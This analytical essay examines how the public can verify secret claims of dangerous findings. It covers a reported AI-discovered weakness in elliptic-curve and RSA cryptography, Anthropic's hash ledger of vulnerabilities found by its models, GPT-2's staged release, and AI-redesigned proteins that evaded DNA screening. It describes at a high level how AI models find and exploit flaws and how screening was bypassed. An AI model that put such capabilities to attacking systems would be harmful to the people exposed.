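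| Possible discovery | What an attacker would need | Fit with the companies' statement of December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A better attack for ordinary computers | Enough money to run it | Good |
| A better attack for quantum computers | A quantum computer, though a smaller or less reliable one than experts had thought | Possible |
| Better error correction in quantum computers | The same | Poor, since this improves the machine and exposes no weakness in the mathematics |

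The three would call for very different levels of alarm. Postlethwaite said an efficient attack on an ordinary computer would be "fairly serious". Nobody could use the other two until someone built a large enough quantum computer, though they could make that happen sooner. A specialist who had read every official statement on December 3 still could not tell whether an attack would work on existing computers.

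The December 5 statement narrowed the possibilities a little, as the table's last column shows. Valsorda had already argued that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a "significant threat" without major progress in building quantum computers, which the NSA had not mentioned. The NSA also listed the discoveries "alongside" its concerns about quantum computing, as if they were separate. This reading is probably right, but it depends on the NSA having chosen its words carefully.

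Valsorda tried to work out from the NSA's guidance which cryptography was at risk. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds, including elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521, and accepted P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

Ryan Hurst, who has long experience with such migrations, read the same list and was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he notes that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack.

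Hurst's objection is good, because if the NSA would have written the list anyway, the list is not evidence about which cryptography the discoveries affect. Matishak and Martin (2026) also point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems in the first place.

On November 30 The Information reported a leak from OpenAI, whose research chief had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break encryption. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the fields he named, which included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. Those cover RSA, elliptic curves and the main post-quantum standards, so the leak ruled out little that an outsider might have guessed.

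Without a public proof, rumours spread. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, traces how "encryption is broken" became "RSA and ECC are broken" (ECC is elliptic-curve cryptography), and then a specific guess that breaking an *N*-bit elliptic curve would take about 2^(*N*/3) steps instead of 2^(*N*/2). Nobody has confirmed this guess, but it shows how little the word "broken" conveys. For a 256-bit curve, the work would fall from 2^128 steps to about 2^85, a several-trillion-fold reduction. Cook estimates that the energy for one attack would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion, so almost nobody could afford to break a curve that a cryptographer would call broken.

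### What a hash would have added

Anthropic already posts hashes of software flaws on a public ledger, but its joint statement with OpenAI contained none. Adding a hash would have taken little effort and revealed almost nothing, provided the companies included a long random value in the hashed text.

A hash posted on December 5 would have committed the companies to what they had written by that day. Without one, they could later describe almost any result as the one they had meant. If the weakness turned out to be minor, or somebody else published a better attack in the spring, the public could not check what the companies had in December.

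An earlier hash would have been more useful. If each company had posted one when it made its discovery, before hearing about the other's, opening both would support their claim to have found the weaknesses separately. It would not prove the claim, because the companies could have talked before either posted anything. Unlike a hash posted in December, it would also reveal roughly when each company had its result, which they have chosen to keep secret.

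The agencies wrote that the threat was not "immediate and widespread", presumably based on an estimate of what an attack would cost. They could also have posted a hash of that estimate, which would have let others check later whether the agencies had described it honestly. The hash could not have shown that the estimate was sound.

### What a zero-knowledge proof would have added

A zero-knowledge proof could have shown outsiders some of what they most wanted to know, such as how much computation the attack needs or what key size it breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that the rumour about elliptic curves were true. On a 60-bit curve, the best public method takes about 2^30 (a billion) steps, while the rumoured attack would take about 2^20 (a million). The companies could run their secret program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, as Google did with its circuits, and prove that it solved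 a set of test problems within a million steps each.

Someone who knows the curve in advance can spend a long time preparing a large table for it, and then solve problems on that curve quickly by ordinary methods. The rule that generates the tests would therefore also have to pick the curve, in a way the prover could not predict.

Even a well-designed proof would cover only 60-bit curves, so readers would have to infer how the attack performs at 256 bits. They could overestimate it if the attack slows down at larger sizes. They could underestimate it if the attack has a large fixed overhead, which could make it look useless at 60 bits even if it were very effective at 256.

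The proof's statement has to be public, so it would also reveal that the target is elliptic curves and that the attack takes about as many steps as the cube root of the number of possible keys. A rival laboratory could then give its own models the problem and the answer to aim for. Gidney regretted giving competitors similar help when Google published its qubit and gate counts.

The companies could hide the target by proving a vaguer statement, for example that their method beats the best public attack on at least one of RSA, elliptic curves and older Diffie-Hellman systems. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing which one. But most people already believed this by December 5, and the proof would not help a defender decide what to replace first.

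The labs may also have had promising mathematics but no finished attack, in which case they would have had nothing to run on test problems as proof.

With either tool, somebody would still have to judge whether a foreign intelligence agency already had the method, how many recorded messages it could open, how much it would pay to read one, and how soon the owners could switch. Few people outside the agencies know enough about both foreign intelligence and mathematics to make those judgements.

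### The NSA and the NCSC as evaluators

The NSA has obvious strengths as an evaluator. It says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. It can also see classified reports about what other countries can do, so it may be the only body that could say anything useful about whether a result would be new to governments.

The NSA also breaks codes. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The agency's record gives people reason to worry, because it put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. That record also led cryptographers to suspect the NSA of rigging a set of standard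 elliptic curves, but in October 2026 Anthropic's researchers largely cleared it of that.

The conflict of interest matters more for some claims than for others. An agency that wants to read other people's messages works against its own interest by telling them to replace their encryption, so the NSA's warning that some cryptography is weak deserves extra trust. Its reassurance that nobody faces an immediate and widespread threat deserves less, because an agency with a working attack would want people to stay calm and keep using the old systems. The NSA said both things on the same day, and most people will act on the advice to switch quickly.

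British confirmation adds less than it seems to. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and that questions about who made it were "for NSA". He did not say whether his own experts had checked the mathematics before he called it valid. If the NCSC relied mainly on the NSA's analysis, its agreement mostly repeats the NSA's opinion. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, so it has the same conflict as the NSA.

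None of the agencies said what it had seen or tested, how confident it was, or whether any of its experts disagreed. The bird-flu board had also looked at classified evidence, and it still published its reasons and its split vote.

Outside experts could not easily supply the missing information. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, did say his company "were briefed", and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Postlethwaite found the tone of the post slightly unhelpful and noted that Prince later moderated it. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms, and the confidence it expressed on December 3 seems to have concerned only the published lattice work.

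### Why the agencies may have been right to say so little

The case for withholding the details is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed", so no vendor can patch them. People have to replace the algorithms, which takes years. Meanwhile, anyone with a capable AI model could start looking for the same result as soon as somebody named the target.

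Most defenders also don't need to know the target, because the advice would be the same whatever it was. Postlethwaite said all three of his explanations were consistent with moving to post-quantum cryptography. Hurst and Valsorda disagreed about elliptic curves but agreed on what to do next. If an agency can tell people how to protect themselves without telling attackers where to look, it has a good reason not to name the target.

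The secrecy seems more likely to last months than years, which may not be long enough. Reuters reported that some estimates put Chinese AI models 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory repeated the discovery 90 days after Anthropic paused its work in October, it would have it in January. That estimate is rough, since a laboratory with equally good models might not ask them the same question. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems elsewhere is the end of 2030.

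Silence about which algorithms are affected also hurts people who cannot switch yet. The NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, while Prince told people to assume RSA was affected. A company with old equipment could reasonably wonder whether moving to RSA would waste money. The NSA's advice is the better guide, because it would be strange for the agency to recommend RSA for classified systems while knowing of a practical attack on it. Naming just the affected family of algorithms would have resolved the conflict, but it would also have shown everyone where to search.

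Soghoian worries most that a panicked, badly tested migration will take important systems down. Markets did panic. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while cybersecurity stocks soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and Reuters attributes bitcoin's fall to the warnings. These price moves reflect traders' fear but are not evidence of danger, since most traders presumably had the same few sentences to go on as everyone else.

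The rules the NSA is considering would greatly expand its own role as evaluator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended government control over who sees such work and when, on national security grounds. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

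The proposal would also affect who can check the NSA. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose the right to see their own results. An independent panel such as CIRG could then review a secret finding only if the government cleared its members, and the NSA would have seen the finding before the panel knew it existed.

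## What later disclosure settles, and how it combines with proof and attestation

The public may not learn for years exactly what weaknesses lay behind the December warnings. With most software flaws, though, the finder plans from the start to publish the details once a fix is available, so anyone can then examine what only the evaluators had seen. Anthropic's ledger of hashes is a good place to see how much disclosure settles, because the company has made thousands of commitments and has begun to open them.

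### From sealed entry to published flaw

When Anthropic decides to report a flaw that its models have found in open-source software, it writes the details into a file with a fixed format. According to Anthropic, the file includes the project's name, the exact version of the code, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, and the severity ratings that the model and any outside reviewer had given it at that point. The company hashes the file and posts the hash.

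The listed contents do not include a random value, which commitments normally need to stop people from testing guesses. Leaving it out is probably safe, since an attacker would have to guess several paragraphs of description word for word. Michael DeBono guessed the text behind Charles Hoskinson's hash only because it was the title of a paper.

At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the project's maintainers, the entry also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it includes the project's name, the type of flaw and a link to the original file, so anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash.

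| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Entries on the ledger | about 1,600 | 7,349 |
| Opened entries | 27 | at least 98 |

Anthropic gives no total for opened entries, but its lists of public advisories include 98 different findings. If there are no others, it has opened about one entry in 75. The dashboard's count of 5,087 "disclosed" flaws could mislead a quick reader, because Anthropic uses the word there to mean reported to maintainers, not made public.

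### What opened entries let outsiders check

Once an entry is open, a sceptic can install the old version of the program, follow the instructions and see whether the attack works. Nobody then has to trust Anthropic or its reviewers about that flaw. The sceptic can also compare the severity rating in the sealed file with the maintainer's later one. Anthropic cannot lower an embarrassing rating without detection, because the file would no longer match its hash.

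Opened entries can also show that a finding was less new than it seemed. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes several flaws that appear to have had a patch before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found those flaws themselves, or another researcher may have found them first, as AISLE did with the OpenSSL flaw. Published details also let companies search their old records for signs of the attack. Any signs they find show that somebody was using it before the announcement, but a search that finds none can't rule out attacks on people who kept no records.

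Readers still have to take the unopened entries, up to 7,251 of them, on trust. The 98 good entries among those opened are only modest evidence about the rest, because an entry usually opens after a repair. Flaws that are easy to confirm and fix therefore tend to appear early, while a mistaken report might go unanswered for months.

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and judged 94.2% of them real, including some that other people had already reported. But Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without this independent check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. In November it also lowered three of its totals, which had been too high because many reported flaws duplicated others on its own list. Publishing that correction is a reason to trust the company a little more.

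### What the critics of the April announcement have learned

Anthropic first used hashes this way in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The announcement included 15 hashes, separate from the ledger's, for reports and working attacks that the company could not yet publish. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty".

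Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, thought that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had given the public too little to judge by. They compared the announcement to a highlight reel and wanted to see the full results, especially how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. One reader, K.S., commented that there was no flood of critical patches and so no evidence for the model's abilities.

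Later evidence has weakened K.S.'s objection. By November maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws. One of them, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The model has also worked well for organisations searching their own code. Anthropic reported in May that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with it, and that Cloudflare's team thought it raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

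The false alarm rate is only partly known. About 6% of the reported flaws that outside firms reviewed were false alarms. But the firms reviewed only a sixth of everything the models had flagged, and Anthropic chose what to send them, giving priority to the flaws that looked most severe. The error rate among the rest could be much higher.

Schneier and Lie also worried about software that few people study, such as the software in medical devices and industrial controls. They thought the model would be weakest there on its own but could greatly help an attacker who knew the field. The ledger can't address that worry because it covers only open-source projects.

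Opened hashes reveal fairly little about how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was, which mattered for the decision to restrict it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, studied that question using about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. This is better evidence about the model than any number of opened hashes, because an opened hash shows that Claude found a flaw but not that another model would have missed it.

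Garrity complained instead that Anthropic was not opening entries on time. Nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, he counted ten that had passed the company's 90-day deadline, with 168 more due in the next month. The 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by May 22 were all more than 90 days old by late August. Most of those were overdue by November, unless Anthropic has opened far more entries than its advisory lists show. Duplicates and extensions would explain some of them.

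Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some high- and critical-severity flaws have passed the deadline without publication. The company is giving maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. For serious flaws it reports from January 2027, it will cut the whole disclosure window from 90 days to 30. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the overdue flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

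The delay is defensible because some maintainers had told Anthropic that they needed more time to write patches, and publishing a flaw on schedule before it is fixed can harm the program's users. But each extension also makes outsiders wait longer to check what the company said.

### A successful repair hides the danger

Opening an entry shows what the flaw was, but not what would have happened if attackers had learned of it. If the repair works, the harm never occurs, so the absence of harm doesn't show whether the flaw was dangerous.

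Even a leak may reveal little about how dangerous a result was. In the original version of the mail-server example, Priya's attack raised attackers' chance of success from 2% to 5% per attempt, or three extra successes in 100 attempts a year. The expected harm was $30 million a year, which made the attack well worth worrying about. But suppose it leaks to all the attackers and the vendor takes a month to fix the flaw. The expected number of extra successes in that month is 0.25, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

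Some people are slow to install a patch, and attacks on their machines can show that a flaw was useful to attackers. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was. In one test, Mythos Preview turned an already patched flaw into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000. But attacks that come after a patch can't show how much harm attackers would have done before it, when everyone was exposed and far fewer people knew about the flaw.

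p0 also changes between sealing and opening. Anthropic shortened its deadlines partly because, as models improved, it was seeing more people rediscover the same flaws. Suppose a company seals a flaw in April that only its restricted model can find, and opens it in October, when any free model finds it in ten minutes. Someone who tries it in October will conclude that the finding gave attackers almost no uplift. That would be true of October, but the company had to decide in April, when no other model could find the flaw.

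Evaluators can protect themselves from this by writing down a forecast when they first see the finding and sealing it with the document. A useful forecast has numbers and a date:

- a 20% chance that somebody else reports the flaw before the fix
- a 60% chance that at least a tenth of servers are still exposed after a month
- a 30% chance that a skilled team without the document finds the flaw within two weeks

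One forecast proves very little, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. But a ledger with thousands of entries is enough to test evaluators' forecasts. If they gave 200 flaws a 20% chance of rediscovery, other people should have found about 40 of them. If other people found 90, the evaluators overrated how new their findings were. Anthropic's sealed files already include severity ratings, so adding a few forecasts would be easy.

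The third forecast needs a test, and evaluators can run part of it after the opening. They can save copies of April's best public AI models, run them on the old program in October, and count how often they find the flaw. Because these models were trained before the opening, their training data can't include the disclosure. It is harder to keep human testers from learning about the flaw. Some of April's best models may run only on a company's own servers, so someone would have to arrange for copies in advance.

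### GPT-2 and the harm that did not appear

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, which was new in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper about it and released a small version, but withheld the full one. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November.

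When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but conceded that it could not know about every threat. It had also worked with outside researchers on the risks. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

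People still bring up GPT-2 as the standard example of an AI company crying wolf. The lack of visible misuse does count against OpenAI's fears, but less than it seems to. Spam doesn't come with a label naming the model that wrote it. Suppose that in February there was a 30% chance that the full model would cause serious misuse. If it did, OpenAI would have missed it half the time, and if it did not, OpenAI would have reported nothing 95% of the time. After a report of no misuse, the chance is

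(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 18%

That is a real drop from 30%, but it does not show that the model was safe. The numbers are invented, and someone who thinks OpenAI was very good at spotting misuse should lower the estimate further.

In August, two other researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt the full model and published their copy. For the last few months of OpenAI's delay, anyone determined to misuse a model of that size could do so without OpenAI's help. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm after August, and OpenAI's caution alone doesn't explain why nothing happened. The delay may have prevented some harm earlier, or given people time to work on detecting machine-written text, but there is no way to test what an immediate release would have done.

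Whether the caution was a mistake depends on what OpenAI could reasonably have believed in February and what was lost by delaying. A driver who wears a seatbelt and arrives safely hasn't made a mistake. OpenAI's decision would be easier to judge if the company had published numerical forecasts at the start, such as the number of spam campaigns it expected within six months.

### Findings that may never be safe to publish

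GPT-2's secrecy was expected to be temporary. But in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a study in *Science* whose most sensitive data may never become public.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, mainly by comparing them with known sequences. The Microsoft team used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants, and found that the screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins in a laboratory, so it had only predictions of whether the variants would work.

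This is close to coordinated disclosure for software, except that the repair was incomplete. Some variants still got past the updated tools, and some DNA manufacturers don't screen their orders. The team published its main results and an outline of its methods. It gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that controls who can see them. Applicants have to identify themselves and explain what they want the material for, and the conditions for access are stricter for more hazardous material.

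Tiered access of this kind is better than asking the authors to choose a few reviewers. New experts can keep applying for years, including people who doubt the results, and IBBIS has less reason than the authors to turn away a critic. But only the approved readers get disclosure, so when they report that the data support the paper, everyone else still relies on an attestation. A public hash of the data would help a little, because each approved reader could confirm that the authors had not changed the files since publication.

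Sharing the data with more people makes the arrangement more useful but also riskier. If 200 people receive the data and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. This is a reason to keep the most dangerous part small and to let applicants run tests on the custodian's own computers where possible.

### What a promise to open is worth

A holder who promises to open a commitment on a known date has a reason not to exaggerate if they would lose business or respect should the document prove weak. This is a signalling argument, because the evidence comes from what a liar would lose by making the promise.

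If *G* is what the holder gains by bluffing, *L* is what exposure would cost, and *q* is the chance of exposure, bluffing pays when

*G* > *q* × *L*

Suppose a false alarm would bring a company $3 million of new business, and exposure would cost it $20 million. Bluffing pays if the chance of exposure, *q*, is below 15%. If the company sets a firm date and the public is attentive, *q* might be 80%, and the promise would be decent evidence that the company at least believes the alarm is real. Without a date, *q* might be 5%, and the promise would be very weak evidence.

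Opening a document exposes a fake much more reliably than it exposes an exaggeration. If the file is empty or the attack fails, everyone can see it. But if the attack is real and the company overstated its danger, the company can say that the repair came just in time, because nobody observes the harm that a repair prevents. So *q* may be 80% for a lie about whether an attack works and 10% for a lie about how much damage it would do. This makes a promise to open reasonable evidence that a finding is true, but much weaker evidence that it is dangerous.

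The argument also fails when the holder is honestly mistaken, as Tom was, has no reputation to lose, or collects the money before the opening. For example, a start-up might raise funds on the announcement and plan to be gone before anyone checks.

A large ledger also weakens the signal, because few readers will notice one feeble entry among 7,349. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the hash stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn, but outsiders can't tell whether the flaw was imaginary, the flaw was already known, or the entry was edited and re-entered. They can still count the withdrawals, which gives some protection against a company that seals everything and reveals only its successes.

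The date is the weakest part of Anthropic's promise. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes the deadlines as targets, allows extensions, and lets the company adjust them in extenuating circumstances. The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz notes that the company did not say which deadline those follow. These exceptions are mostly sensible for protecting users, but they also let the company choose when outsiders may check its work, which lowers *q*.

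A holder could keep the flexibility to delay disclosure, and most of the signal, by giving the document and its random value to a neutral evaluator. If the disclosure date arrives and the flaw is still unrepaired, the evaluator privately checks the document against the hash and publishes a short statement that the document matches, that the attack works, and that the delay is justified. If the holder wants a delay only to avoid embarrassment, the evaluator publishes the document.

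### The four kinds of evidence together

The table compares the four kinds of evidence on each of the claims contained in "we found something dangerous".

| Claim | Hash | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document existed by a certain date | Yes, after opening, if the posting has a reliable date | Shows that the prover holds it now, if the statement covers that | Evaluators can confirm they saw it | Shows the document, but needs the hash for the date |
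| The finding is true | No | Only the proved statement | Yes, as far as they tested it | Anyone can test it |
| Attackers lack it | No | No | An informed estimate | Can show that somebody had it, but rarely that nobody did |
| It would help them | No | No | An estimate or a trial | Anyone can run a trial, against a newer baseline |
| The harm would be great | No | No, though it can include public facts about who is exposed | An estimate | Shows who was exposed, but not the harm a repair prevented |

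Suppose Priya uses all four for her mail-server attack. On March 2 she writes up the attack, adds her own forecasts, and posts a hash through a timestamping service. Nobody else should worry more than before, since Tom and Lena could have posted hashes too.

On March 9 she publishes a zero-knowledge proof that her document contains an attack that retrieves a random password from a standard copy of the server. The attack works only when an optional calendar feature is on, and the proof's statement has to describe the test machine. Turning on only that feature would tell attackers where to look, so she uses a machine with every optional feature on. This protects the secret but also hides that most servers are safe. Readers know that the attack works on at least one realistic machine, which rules out Tom's mistake, but Lena's textbook trick could still pass the same test.

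Five evaluators, whom Priya and the vendor chose together, publish their statement on March 16. They have run the attack on their own servers and think it would greatly help a skilled criminal group. About a tenth of servers are exposed. They estimate that if the attack leaked that day and the vendor needed a month to fix it, the harm would be between $125,000 and $1.25 million, depending on whether attackers could pick out the exposed servers. They give a 10% chance that criminals already have it. One of the five thinks common alarm systems would stop most attempts. Before this statement, outsiders had no good reason to believe that the attack was dangerous, and they did not know that most users were safe.

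The vendor releases a repair on April 13. Priya opens her commitment on May 13, and the hash matches. Other researchers install the old version and break into it within an afternoon. Nobody reports a theft in the weeks after the repair, but the researchers would expect that whether the $1.25 million estimate was right or ten times too high.

But now that companies know what to look for, they search their old records, and two find that someone used the same attack in January. The evaluators' 10% estimate may still have been reasonable, since one such estimate in ten should turn out this way. But those attackers would have learned nothing from publication, and their victims had needed the repair for at least a month before Priya posted her hash.
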